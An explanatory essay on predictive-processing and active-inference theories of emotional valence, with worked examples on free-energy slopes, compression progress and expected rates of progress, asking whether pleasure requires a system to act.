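# Predictive-processing and active-inference theories of valence, and whether they require action

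## What do these theories explain, and which ideas do they use?

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, such as how good a warm bath feels or how bad a toothache feels. One family of theories tries to explain valence in terms of prediction, building on predictive processing and active inference. Predictive processing is the view that a brain continually predicts its own sensory inputs and uses the errors to correct itself. Active inference is a mathematical framework that extends this idea from perception to action. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) describes the framework's core idea that brain activity approximates Bayesian inference, with one scheme for working out both what is causing the present inputs and which sequence of actions leads to favourable states.

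Neither predictive processing nor active inference began as a theory of feeling. In *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, Joffily and Coricelli (2013) said that nobody had yet brought emotion into the framework. They proposed that a state is good for a system when its free energy, a quantity close to prediction error, is falling. Others have since tied good feeling to rising confidence in one's own plans, or to falling uncertainty about what the body needs. All of these proposals make valence depend on how prediction is going, but they differ on whether a system that never acts, and has no model of itself acting, could feel anything good.

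### Valence and its neighbours

Here, "valence" means only how good or bad an experience feels, although emotion researchers also use the word for facial expressions and for the events that provoke emotions. Positive valence is pleasure in the broad sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005), which includes joy, gladness, liking and enjoyment.

Arousal is distinct from valence. Contentment after a meal and elation at a win are both pleasant, but elation is far more arousing. Likewise, gloom and terror are both unpleasant, but terror is far more arousing. In computer science, reward is a number issued by an environment, and a learning algorithm adjusts behaviour to collect more of it. This definition does not involve feeling. Active inference usually specifies preferred observations instead of a reward.

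Wanting is harder to separate from pleasure, since people mostly want what they enjoy. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses cases in which pleasure and motivation seem to separate. This matters because if pleasure were a kind of wanting, and wanting were a disposition to act, a system with no such dispositions would lack pleasure by definition, leaving little to investigate.

Finally, a theory of valence tries to explain what makes an experience good or bad, and it can succeed without explaining why there is any experience at all. Valence is distinct from consciousness, since an experience, such as looking at a grey wall, may be neither pleasant nor unpleasant. A simple computer program could satisfy most of the equations below, and few people would conclude that it feels something. Each theory is therefore best read as a conditional claim that if a system has experiences,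 the quantity the theory proposes determines how good they are.

### Prediction error and free energy

A generative model is a probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce a system's inputs. Its basic parts are a prior, p(s), which gives the probability of each hidden state s before any input arrives, and a likelihood, p(o | s), which gives the probability of the input o if the state is s.

For example, a lizard's surroundings may be in one of two hidden states, a warm place or a cold place. The lizard has evolved to expect warmth, with a prior of 0.8 for the warm place and 0.2 for the cold one. Its skin feels warm nine times in ten in a warm place, and cold nine times in ten in a cold place. Now its skin feels cold. Under the lizard's model, the probability of that input is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. Bayes' rule then lowers the probability of the warm place from 0.8 to 0.08/0.26,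 or about 0.31. The surprise of the input is the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln 0.26, or about 1.35.

With two states this takes a line of arithmetic. With many hidden factors it soon becomes unmanageable. *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise* gives the example of a citrus aroma, whose probability is a sum over every combination of grape variety, region, winemaking technique and so on. Active inference avoids the sum. The system holds an approximate belief, q(s), and adjusts it to lower the variational free energy:

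F = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)) − ln p(o)

("Belief" is a technical word here, for a probability distribution.) KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another and is never negative. So F can never fall below the surprise, −ln p(o), and it reaches the surprise only when q matches the exact posterior. This form still contains the posterior that the system could not compute. A rearrangement gets rid of it:

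F = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − E<sub>q</sub>(ln p(o | s))

In this form, free energy is complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the KL term, which measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. Accuracy is the average log probability of the input under the belief.

Before the lizard revises its belief, q equals the prior and complexity is zero. Accuracy is 0.8 × ln 0.1 + 0.2 × ln 0.9 = −1.86, so F is 1.86. After the revision, complexity rises to 0.57, accuracy improves to −0.78, and F falls to 1.35. F now equals the surprise, so no further change of belief can lower it.

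A different input can lower it. Joffily and Coricelli point out that accuracy, unlike complexity, depends on action, because action changes what the senses receive. If the lizard crawls into the sun and its skin feels warm, that input has probability 0.74 under the same prior.

| Input and belief | Probability given to "warm place" | Complexity | Accuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold skin, before updating | 0.80 | 0 | −1.86 | 1.86 |
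| Cold skin, after updating | 0.31 | 0.57 | −0.78 | 1.35 |
| Warm skin, before updating | 0.80 | 0 | −0.54 | 0.54 |
| Warm skin, after updating | 0.97 | 0.14 | −0.16 | 0.30 |

Perception lowers F by changing beliefs to fit the inputs, and action lowers it by changing the inputs to fit the beliefs. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) adds learning, which changes the parameters of the generative model.

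The table's calculation restarts from the lizard's built-in prior when the warm input arrives. If the lizard had kept its revised belief, which gave the warm place a probability of only 0.31, the warm input would at first have raised F to 2.19 because it contradicts that belief. An expectation can drive action, and so serve as a goal, only if it partly resists contrary evidence. Joffily and Coricelli accept that the framework replaces desired states with expected ones, and they note that an animal with the wrong expectations, such as a rabbit that expects to visit foxes, has a lower chance of survival.

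For quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature, and with Gaussian probabilities, lowering F amounts to lowering squared prediction errors, each weighted by its precision. *From Representation to Enactment* (2025) writes the prediction error as ε = o − g(μ), where μ is the system's current estimate of the hidden state and g turns that estimate into a predicted input. Precision is the inverse of the variance and represents how much a signal should be trusted. A temperature reading that is two degrees off adds ½ × 1 × 2² = 2 to the total when its precision is 1, but only 0.5 when its precision is ¼. Lowering the precision therefore also reduces an error's weight, but a further term in F increases as precision falls, so a system cannot escape all error by ignoring its senses.

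### Plans and expected free energy

F scores inputs that have already arrived, so choosing what to do requires a score for future inputs. In this literature, a policy is a sequence of actions that a system considers (reinforcement learning uses the word differently). These actions may be bodily or mental, such as shifting attention without moving the eyes. They can influence only some of what a model predicts. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) separates the paths that a system can bring about by acting, such as where it is looking, from the rest.

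Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2025), in *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time*, give the score, the expected free energy, in a form that is easy to read:

G(π) = KL(q(o | π) ‖ p<sub>C</sub>(o)) + E<sub>q(s | π)</sub>(H(p(o | s)))

Here π is the policy and q(o | π) is the set of inputs the system predicts if it follows π. The distribution p<sub>C</sub> holds the prior preferences, the outcomes the system is built or has learned to expect. The KL term is the risk, the distance between the predicted and the preferred outcomes. The other term is the ambiguity, the average uncertainty (entropy, H) the system would have about its observations even if it knew the hidden state. A policy with lower G is better.

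Suppose the lizard has felt the cold and is comparing staying put with crawling into the sun. Its preferences assign warm skin a probability of 0.9. If it stays, it predicts warm skin with probability 0.35. If it expects the sunny spot to be warm with probability 0.95, it predicts warm skin with probability 0.86 after crawling there. Ambiguity is 0.33 for both options because its skin senses temperature equally reliably in both places. Risk is 0.90 for staying and 0.01 for moving, so G is 1.22 for staying and 0.33 for moving.

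In the scheme of van Oostrum and colleagues, the agent then samples a policy with probability proportional to e<sup>−G</sup>. It carries out only the first action, discards the rest of the plan and starts again at the next moment. The lizard would move with probability 0.71. Many versions first multiply G by a precision. With a precision of 4, the same two scores raise the lizard's probability of moving to 0.97. This precision expresses confidence in a set of plans, not trust in a thermometer. One theory of valence builds on updates to this kind of confidence and calls these updates affective charge.

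G can also be written as expected cost minus expected information gain, which explains why active inference agents explore. Van Oostrum and colleagues illustrate their scheme with a T-shaped maze. A reward lies in either the left or the right arm. The agent considers the two equally likely and cannot leave an arm once it has entered. A cue at a third location shows which arm holds the reward. Going to the cue yields no reward, but it provides an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69, which lowers G.

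*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) maps the complexity and inaccuracy terms of variational free energy (F) onto the risk and ambiguity terms of expected free energy (G). It also says that the two are different kinds of quantity, because F is a bound on surprise and G is not a bound on anything. This matters for theories of valence because a system with only inputs and beliefs has an F but no G until there are policies to score.

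Authors also disagree about whether preferences are part of the generative model. Van Oostrum and colleagues treat p<sub>C</sub> as given to the agent and separate from the generative model. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) interpret preferences as priors of the generative model, so that to prefer warmth is to expect it. On this reading, something that never acts could still have preferences of a sort, which its inputs could meet or fail to meet.

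### The boundary of a system

Describing a system's inputs and actions requires saying where the system ends. Friston and colleagues do this with a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates the system's internal states from the external states around it. The blanket consists of sensory states, which external states can influence, and active states, which internal states can influence. Internal and external states never affect each other directly, so once the paths of the blanket states are known, the internal and external states carry no further information about each other. Friston and colleagues give the example of a single cell, where the surface membrane supplies the sensory states and the actin filaments beneath it supply the active states. How much a blanket proves about minds is disputed, but the vocabulary is useful either way.

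### Where a system's own actions enter

The ideas so far form a ladder, on which each model keeps what the one before it had and adds something.

| Step | What the model gains | The system's own actions |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Hidden states and inputs; beliefs that lower F | Absent |
| Anticipation | Rules for how one state follows another, p(s′ ∣ s) | Absent |
| Action | Inputs that depend on what the system does; for planning, also p(s′ ∣ s, a), policies and G | Enter here |
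| Confidence in action | A precision on policies, revised as evidence comes in | Presupposed |

At the second step, a system can forecast its inputs, detect its errors, and register that those errors are shrinking, even if it has no symbol for its own actions. A weather model that has no influence on the weather is an example.

The action a enters at the third step, either through the sensory input or within the generative model. In Joffily and Coricelli's formula, sensory input is a function of a, and the generative model need not represent action. Friston and colleagues compare simple behaviour of this type to a thermostat, whose output changes to cancel the present error. In the equations of van Oostrum and colleagues, the generative model includes a as a condition on how states change. Only this second arrangement gives the system an action model, a part of its generative model that represents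 what would follow from each of its own policies. The fourth step requires an action model because it concerns confidence in plans, and a system without an action model has no plans. Theories that place valence at the second step therefore have different implications for a passive system than theories that place it at the fourth.

### Pleasure without a use for it

The disagreement has a remote application. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considered computing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. Shulman called it hedonium and its counterpart for pain dolorium, and by default expected the two to be equally efficient. EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits the post with introducing the term "hedonium".

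Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, described how an AI with pleasure as its final goal might produce it. The AI would leave out any mental faculty that pleasure does not need. It might simulate only the reward circuits, without memory, language, the senses or executive function (the capacity to plan and control one's behaviour). It might also replace frequently repeated computations with lookups in a stored table.

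Each of those cuts presupposes a theory of valence. If pleasure is falling prediction error, a designer who removes perception must leave the system some inputs to predict. If pleasure is growing confidence in one's plans, removing executive function may remove the pleasure. And if updating beliefs is what feels good, a stored table is a doubtful replacement for it. Bostrom's wording allows for this, since the AI's own definition of pleasure determines which shortcuts it can take.

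In a related objection to Shulman, Knutsson (2017) argues that it is very unclear what the units of pleasure are supposed to be, so asking how many of them a joule could produce resembles asking whether fear is more energy-efficient than pride. One of the main academic proposals is to count just noticeable differences in pleasure, but Knutsson finds it even less clear what such a difference would be in optimised hardware. The prediction-based theories offer other quantities to measure, such as a rate of change in F, but whether these measure pleasure is in doubt. The EA Forum post *Illusionists should try to build hedonium* acknowledges that there is no blueprint for building it.

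### Four things that "acting" can mean

Whether such matter could produce pleasure without acting depends on what "acting" means. The word can refer to at least four conditions, and a system can meet some but not others.

Whether a system is moving now is the easiest thing to check and probably the least important. A lizard basking on a rock is not moving, but no one supposes it must move before it can feel comfortable.

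Friston and colleagues treat the ability to act as having active states, and they call a thing without them an inert particle. In their mathematics, an inert particle can still make inferences, because the equations for its internal states take the form of a Bayesian filter, a generalised relative of the Kalman filters that engineers use to track aircraft from noisy radar. The formalism therefore doesn't make belief updating depend on an ability to act. The same paper nonetheless limits claims about mind to active particles, because an inert particle's internal states can't be detected from outside, so no observer could tell whether it was minimising free energy. This is a reason to make no claims about the minds of inert particles, but it doesn't show that they have no inner life.

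Selecting among policies, in the sense of comparing possible futures, is different from being able to act. A thermostat acts but never makes such a comparison, and a fully paralysed person may weigh plans without carrying any of them out.

Modelling one's own actions is the condition authors most often merge with selection. Friston and colleagues call something a "strange particle" only if its active states do not directly influence its internal states, so that it has to infer its own actions from their sensory consequences. They cautiously suggest that strange particles may be the right kind of particle for describing sentient behaviour.

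*Active inference for action-unaware agents* shows that the condition must distinguish knowing what one's actions would do from knowing which actions one has just taken. The term "action model" covers only the first. The paper compares simulated agents that know which actions they have taken with agents that must infer them from recent observations. Both kinds have a model of what each action would do, and both choose among policies. In two navigation tasks, the unaware agents achieved comparable performance despite a severe disadvantage.

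A non-acting generator is a hypothetical system built to produce pleasant experience. By definition, it does not move, choose actions or affect anything outside itself, but it could still contain an action model. Engineers could copy the lizard's whole generative model into it, including predictions of what crawling into the sun would do, and feed it the sensory inputs of a warm afternoon, without copying the part that chooses actions.

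## Why would pleasure track falling error and not low error?

Suppose the engineers give their generator a steady, warm afternoon. Its predictions soon match its inputs, and its prediction error stays low until the afternoon ends. If pleasure were low error, the generator would feel pleasure that whole time. But low error is easy to achieve. *Surprisal and Valuation in the Predictive Brain* (Huebner, 2012) discusses the philosopher Andy Clark's admission that an animal could predict its own neural states almost perfectly by staying still in a darkened room. Animals do not live that way. Huebner argues that they must also be able to tell better strategies from worse ones and change their goals when they are full, and that reducing surprise alone explains neither ability.

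Other theorists tie valence to the rate at which prediction error changes, not to its level. On their theories, the steady afternoon is neutral at best, and any pleasure comes earlier, while the generator's errors are still shrinking. The idea is older than active inference and began as a theory about action.

### Speed towards a goal

In 1990 the psychologists Carver and Scheier proposed that feelings depend on how fast a person is approaching a goal. They started from a feedback loop that, like a thermostat, compares the present state with a goal and drives behaviour that closes the gap. Meanwhile, a second loop measures how quickly the gap is closing and compares this speed with a reference speed, roughly the pace the person needs or expects. The person feels the difference between the two speeds as good or bad.

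A student who needs to write two pages an hour should therefore feel good when writing three, even with fifteen pages left, and bad when writing half a page, even with only one page left. Similarly, someone getting away from a danger fast enough feels relief, while someone getting away too slowly feels anxious.

In this theory, a good feeling also means that the goal needs less effort for now. Thürmer, Scheier and Carver tested this in *On the mechanics of goal striving*. After making better progress than they needed towards one goal, people performed worse on it and better on an alternative goal. One experiment showed that positive feedback produced positive affect, and another showed that affect helped to cause the change in effort. *Moving Beyond Discrepancies* (2009) describes two studies in which people's satisfaction depended on both how fast they were progressing and how far they still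 had to go. This result supports Carver and Scheier's view over the view that only distance matters, but it is a problem for a theory in which distance does not matter at all.

Carver and Scheier's second loop monitors behaviour, so it has nothing to monitor in a system that never acts. *Beauty and Uncertainty as Transformative Factors* shows how later theorists removed this restriction by replacing "goal" with "expectation", so that the theory no longer mentions action. A goal is one kind of prior expectation, and progress towards it is one way for prediction error to fall. Prediction error also falls when someone listens to an unfamiliar language on the radio and gradually picks out the words, even though they take no action.

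### Progress in compression

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber reached a rate theory from a different direction, by trying to build curious machines. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, imagines an observer that stores everything it has sensed and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. The fewer bits the observer needs for some data, the more beautiful the data are to it. Their interestingness is the rate at which this beauty grows:

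I(D, O(t)) ∝ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

Here D is the data, O(t) is the state of the observer at time t, and B is the beauty of the data for that observer. In practice the reward is the number of bits saved. If a piece of music takes 1,000 bits to describe on Monday and 700 on Tuesday, because the observer has noticed a repeating pattern, the reward is 300. A dark room might take ten bits on both days, and a screen of white noise 1,000 on both days, so neither yields any reward. Schmidhuber calls both boring.

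Tying pleasure to falling error avoids the dark-room problem and also the opposite problem of rewarding high error. Schmidhuber's first curious systems, in 1990, received rewards in proportion to their prediction errors, on the assumption that a predictor with large errors would improve. Such a system can get stuck in front of white noise, where the errors are always large. His 1991 version rewarded improvements in the predictor instead.

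Schmidhuber's evidence that people work this way is anecdotal. While learning to juggle three balls, Schmidhuber saw an idiotic grin in the mirror each time the balls stayed up longer, first for one second, then two, then four. The same paper proposes experiments in which people would learn to predict sequences of events and rate how rewarding this was. If the theory is right, the ratings should peak when the predictions are improving fastest and fade as the predictions become perfect.

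The theory covers only part of valence. Schmidhuber explicitly leaves out the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day, which comes from reaching a built-in target temperature. The formula leaves it out too, because D stays fixed while the observer changes. The lizard that crawls into the sun gets a better input, but the formula gives it no reward unless it also learns something.

Schmidhuber's full design includes a part that chooses what to do next, and he argues that a curious agent must pick its data as well as analyse it. But that part pursues the reward. The compressor and the measure of its progress are enough to generate the reward, and both would work in a machine that only received radio broadcasts. Schmidhuber might reply that few real audiences are so passive, since people move their eyes when they look at a painting and shift their attention at a concert.

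### Valence as the slope of free energy

Joffily and Coricelli put the rate idea into the terms of free energy. Their generative model is a hierarchy, with sensory data at the bottom and more abstract causes higher up, and each level i has its own free energy, F<sub>i</sub>. They define valence at each level as the negative of its slope:

valence<sub>i</sub>(t) = −F<sub>i</sub>′(t)

Valence at level i is positive when F<sub>i</sub> is falling, negative when it is rising, and zero when it is constant, whether F<sub>i</sub> is high or low. Unlike Carver and Scheier's theory, this definition doesn't compare the rate of change with a reference rate, although *How mood tunes prediction* later reintroduced expectations about the rate. F can fall because the system revises its beliefs or because its input changes, so the definition covers both Schmidhuber's juggling and the hot bath.

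In support, Joffily and Coricelli cite the observation that people get used to a constant level of stimulation and react emotionally when it changes. For example, the end of misery brings happiness rather than a neutral state. They also mention jokes and magic tricks, which please people most when surprise gives way to understanding.

By this definition, the lizard feels pleasure when it concludes that it is probably in a cold place, even though such places are bad for it. F was 1.86 when its skin first felt cold and 1.35 once it had accepted where it probably was, so its valence over that step was +0.51. If the lizard then crawls into the sun while still believing it is in the cold, F jumps to 2.19 and valence is −0.84. F drops to 0.30 only when the lizard updates its belief, which gives a valence of +1.89.

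These odd readings depend on how finely time is divided. If F is computed once per input, after the belief has settled, it falls from 1.35 in the cold to 0.30 in the sun, and the lizard gets a valence of +1.05. Joffily and Coricelli compute it this way in their simulation, but their official definition uses continuous time, which seems to include the moments in between.

They use the hierarchy to explain why surprises can be pleasant and predictable events unpleasant. If an old friend who moved far away suddenly turns up at the door, this violates expectations about where people are, and is unpleasant at that level. It also fulfils a more abstract expectation of being close to loved ones, and is pleasant at that level. The reverse happens when a pedestrian sees a bicycle heading straight for them. The bicycle moves as expected, but this badly violates a higher-level expectation of walking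 down the street uninjured.

This works for both examples, perhaps too easily, because after any event a defender of the theory can probably find one level at which F fell and another at which it rose. Joffily and Coricelli anticipate the objection that such a theory can't be falsified. They reply that researchers should first fix a particular generative model and then test the theory under it, for instance by fitting the model to people's behaviour in a task and comparing the slope of F with how good those people say they feel. They also guess that felt valence depends more on the higher levels and felt surprise more on the lower ones. The reply is fair, but it means that the definition gives no predictions about anyone's feelings until someone has specified the levels and decided which of them count.

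### Seven emotions from two signs

The slope, F′, determines only whether a feeling is good or bad. To distinguish particular emotions, Joffily and Coricelli add the second derivative, F″, which is positive when the slope is increasing. They compare F′ to velocity and F″ to acceleration.

| Emotion | Valence | F′ | F″ | What F is doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | Positive | Negative | Negative | Falling faster and faster |
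| Happiness | Positive | Negative | Positive | Falling, but more and more slowly |
| Fear | Negative | Positive | Positive | Rising faster and faster |
| Unhappiness | Negative | Positive | Negative | Rising, but more and more slowly |
| Relief | Positive | Just below zero | Negative | Turning from a rise to a fall |
| Disappointment | Negative | Just above zero | Positive | Turning from a fall to a rise |
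| Surprise | Neutral | Zero | Zero | Constant |

In the first two rows, the agent hopes when F is falling ever faster, because most of the improvement still lies ahead, and is happy when the fall is slowing down, because most of the improvement has already happened. Fear and unhappiness are the corresponding states when F is rising. Joffily and Coricelli acknowledge that these labels are an assumption.

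A made-up series of F values at a single level shows how to read the table. In discrete time, valence is the previous F minus the present F. The second difference, which replaces F″, is the present change in F minus the previous change.

| Step | F | Change in F | Valence | Second difference | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | | | | |
| 1 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| 2 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Surprise (neutral) |
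| 3 | 5.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Hope |
| 4 | 4.0 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.0 | Hope |
| 5 | 3.2 | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.7 | Happiness |
| 6 | 3.0 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 | Happiness |
| 7 | 3.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.6 | Disappointment |
| 8 | 4.6 | +1.2 | −1.2 | +0.8 | Fear |
| 9 | 5.2 | +0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | Unhappiness |
| 10 | 5.0 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.8 | Relief |

Valence is highest at step 4, when F is still 4.0. F is lowest at step 6, but valence has fallen to +0.2 by then, the same as at step 10, when F is much higher. The series also illustrates Joffily and Coricelli's point that a system can pass from bad feeling to good only through relief, and from good to bad only through disappointment, because F′ has to cross zero on the way. Each valence is the drop in F over one step, so the valences add up to the first F minus the last, here 6.0 − 5.0 = 1.0. The sum is zero whenever F returns to its starting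 value.

At step 2, F is at its highest and valence is zero. If the series had stayed at 6.0 for a year, valence would have been zero for a year, but people with severe constant pain would not describe their condition as neutral. Lasting contentment is a problem too, since a lizard that has been basking for an hour with all its expectations met also scores zero. Small fluctuations in pain or comfort don't solve the problem, because fluctuations around a constant average produce as much good valence as bad. Joffily and Coricelli do have a term for lasting good or bad feeling, which they call mood, but they choose its value in their learning rule instead of deriving it from the slope of F.

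### What valence does to learning

If valence is only a by-product of inference, it is hard to see why animals would have it. Joffily and Coricelli suggest that it tells an animal when the world has changed. A rising F means that expectations are failing, so old information is probably out of date and the animal should learn quickly from new information. A falling F means that its expectations are holding up, so it can afford to learn slowly. They write this as an adjustment to the system's uncertainty about a hidden state:

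ln σ̂<sub>i</sub> = ln σ<sub>i</sub> + λF<sub>i</sub>′ − τ

The variance σ<sub>i</sub> is the uncertainty that ordinary inference would produce, and σ̂<sub>i</sub> is the uncertainty after the adjustment. The non-negative parameter λ sets how sensitive the system is to its own valence, and τ is the mood. A negative mood adds uncertainty at every step, whatever the inputs, and a positive mood removes it.

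With λ = 0.8 and τ = −0.13, a rise of 0.5 in F multiplies the uncertainty by 1.70, and a fall of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.76. If F does not change, the bad mood alone multiplies it by 1.14. Uncertainty matters because it scales how far the next prediction error moves the system's estimate. Take an agent that is watching a slot machine, thinks a payout as likely as not, and has an uncertainty of 0.5 before the adjustment. In Joffily and Coricelli's equations, one payout raises its estimate of the machine's tendency to pay by 0.35 after the rise in F, but by only 0.17 after the fall. (*Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion*, a 2024 paper, describes the rule the wrong way round, with a rapid fall in free energy speeding learning up.)

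Joffily and Coricelli admit that the rule may look ad hoc. They defend it by comparing it with Levenberg–Marquardt regularisation, an engineering method that makes more cautious updates when an optimisation is not going as expected. The comparison supports the rule as engineering, but it does not make it more likely that the quantity in the rule is a feeling.

### Two spectators at a slot machine

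To test the rule, Joffily and Coricelli simulated two agents that saw the same 320 outcomes from a slot machine that paid either $1 or nothing. For the first 100 outcomes, the probability of a payout was 0.5. For the next 120, it switched between 0.9 and 0.1 every 20 outcomes. The last 100 repeated the first 100 in the same order.

One agent used a model from Mathys and colleagues. The model allowed the machine's tendency to pay to drift, and kept a separate running estimate of how volatile the machine was. Its three fixed parameters were ϑ = 0.5, ω = −2.2 and κ = 1.4. The other agent used a simpler model that assumed the tendency never changed, but it could adjust its uncertainty by the valence rule. Joffily and Coricelli ran this second agent with several settings.

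| Sensitivity λ | Mood τ | What the simpler agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Settled on a payout probability of 0.5 and missed every switch |
| 0 | −0.13 | Followed the switches about as well as the agent that estimated volatility |
| 0.8 | −0.13 | Followed the switches faster, with uncertainty rising after negative valence and falling after positive |

With the negative mood, the simpler agent also settled again in the last 100 outcomes. The agent that estimated volatility was less steady there than in the first 100, although the outcomes were identical. A simpler signal could therefore replace an explicit estimate of volatility, with two hidden states and two parameters instead of three of each. Much of this effect came from mood, though. In the middle row of the table, valence has no influence on learning, and the agent already keeps up. Adding valence made it faster. The mood also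 had to suit the agent, since a much more negative one would have left it too uncertain to distinguish the stable stages from the volatile one.

Philosophers and psychologists usually distinguish hope from happiness by how sure a person is. Someone waiting for a train hopes that it will be on time, and is happy once certain that it is. Joffily and Coricelli's table does not mention certainty, but in a further 100 simulated runs, with λ = 0.4, average uncertainty was higher after hope and fear than after happiness and unhappiness (0.68 against 0.58 in the stable stages, and 1.07 against 0.69 in the volatile one). The emotion labels therefore match ordinary usage in one respect that was not built into their definitions. This only mildly supports the labels, because it concerns the words more than the feelings.

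Neither agent places bets. Both update their estimates from a fixed schedule of outcomes, and no variable in their models represents a possible action. They therefore fall at the passive end of the range from perception to confidence in action. Yet Joffily and Coricelli plot positive and negative valence for the simpler agent throughout, even at λ = 0, when valence has no effect. They say that an agent need not represent its valence to have it. By their definition, the volatility-estimating agent also has valence, although it makes no use of that valence.

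Their theory allows for action, which changes the sensory input, but they stress that their scheme is not tied to any particular generative model, and they chose a model without actions for both agents. So if valence is −F′, acting is one way to make F fall, but a system that only watches can still have positive or negative valence.

### Too many systems

The definition attributes pleasure not only to spectators but also to software that few people believe feels any. Variational free energy came from statistical physics as a way to approximate probability distributions that are hard to compute, and statistical software routinely lowers it. It may fall while a program learns to sort photographs or a filter tracks an aircraft by radar. Training a language model reduces its error in predicting the next word, so on the formula alone, training would be pleasant whenever that error fell, and most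 pleasant near the start, when it usually falls fastest.

Joffily and Coricelli could reasonably answer that their definition, like any theory of valence, applies only to systems that have experiences. But this doesn't settle which systems have them, and if the photograph sorter turned out to, the formula would still imply that its learning is pleasant.

They might prefer to limit the definition to living things. Most of their paper is about biological agents, which must keep F low to avoid falling apart. But the two agents at the slot machine have no bodies and cannot fall apart, and one of them is the paper's only worked example of valence. If valence depends on being alive, the slope of F is at most part of the explanation.

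Another possibility is to count a falling F as valence only where it regulates learning, as it does when λ is above zero. This would exclude a simple filter with a fixed learning rate, but much optimisation software would still qualify, because adjusting the size of updates to recent progress is a standard technique. The method that Joffily and Coricelli cite in defence of their rule does this.

Some later theories count only certain errors. *Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference* (2025) lists the slope of free energy as one of several existing models of valence, but bases its own on errors in an agent's model of itself, weighted by how much they matter to the self. A radar filter has no model of itself. Joffily and Coricelli treat signals from inside and outside the body alike in their equations, but suggest that predictions about the body's internal condition may be an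 especially important target for emotion, since an animal has to keep that condition stable.

In *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, Balduzzi (2026) keeps the idea that valence is a rate, but replaces free energy with the system's overall responsiveness, meaning how strongly its actions would change if its parameters changed. In this theory, valence is the rate at which the system's internal signals, such as hunger or pain, move this responsiveness away from zero or towards it, where zero is roughly death. Only self-sustaining systems can have valence, that is, systems that run down unless their own actions keep them going, as an animal's energy runs down unless it eats.

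Language models fail this test because nothing they do affects their power supply. On Balduzzi's account, their training is not felt either, because it uses a measure of error that someone else imposed and that is unrelated to anything the model needs. Even a robot that recharges its own battery fails if it runs at full capacity until the battery cuts out. A robot would pass if a low charge gradually made it less responsive and it had learned to recharge, although Balduzzi adds that it would also have to be a subject of experience.

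Balduzzi's account excludes many systems, but it also makes valence depend on action again. Valence is still a rate, which can be positive while an animal lies still or sleeps, but the animal must be able to affect its own reserves. A system whose actions made no difference to its survival therefore could not feel anything good or bad. However, Balduzzi uses "action" broadly to mean anything a system emits, including the firing of a single neuron.

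## What changes if progress is compared with the progress expected?

Even in people, most reductions in prediction error produce no feeling. Someone walking down a familiar street corrects small sensory errors at every step and usually feels neither good nor bad about it. For this reason, Van de Cruys (2017), in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, adds to Joffily and Coricelli's view that falling error is pleasant and rising error unpleasant. Van de Cruys proposes that people also learn how fast their errors usually fall in a given situation, and feel strong emotions when the actual speed differs.

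The comparison comes from Carver and Scheier. Van de Cruys gives no equation, but the simplest version would be:

valence = r − r*

Here r is the rate at which prediction error falls, and r* is the rate the system expected. If error falls by 4 per unit of time when the system expected a fall of 6, valence is −2.

Van de Cruys still gives the rate of progress itself a role. Steady progress may bring a diffuse sense of well-being, like the absorption psychologists call flow, while unexpected changes in the rate cause the short, intense episodes people usually call emotions. So a system that makes exactly the progress it expected might feel mildly good or feel little, depending on which signal matters more.

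Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2017) say in *The feeling of grip* that reducing error faster than expected feels good and reducing it more slowly than expected feels bad. A person with a broken leg can still get to the kitchen on crutches, but much more slowly than before, and finds this frustrating. Someone who chats easily with a stranger in a second language is doing better than expected and enjoys it.

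### The same progress, two feelings

Suppose two people learn Portuguese from the same five recordings. One speaks Spanish and expects to miss 9 fewer words in every hundred after each recording. The other speaks only English and expects to miss 3 fewer. Both start by missing 60 and improve at the same rate.

| Lesson | Words missed afterwards | Fall (r) | English speaker, fixed r* | Spanish speaker, fixed r* | English speaker, learned r* | Spanish speaker, learned r* |
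|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | +7 | +1 | +7.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 42 | 8 | +5 | −1 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 36 | 6 | +3 | −3 | −1.3 | −2.8 |
| 4 | 32 | 4 | +1 | −5 | −2.6 | −3.4 |
| 5 | 30 | 2 | −1 | −7 | −3.3 | −3.7 |

With fixed expectations, the third lesson feels good to the English speaker and equally bad to the Spanish speaker, although both miss six fewer words than before. In the last two columns, each learner moves r* halfway towards the latest result after every lesson. The English speaker's pleasure then ends after two lessons, and by the fifth the two learners feel about the same.

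Van de Cruys allows that genes may partly set the expected rate of progress, in which case someone born with a high one would often feel bad even while learning very fast. People may also learn a separate rate for each kind of situation, which would keep their feelings within a certain range and explain why pleasures wear off.

The comparison also changes the sum of a system's feelings over time, which becomes the total fall in error minus the fall expected. A system whose error ends where it began can therefore feel good on balance if it expected its error to rise.

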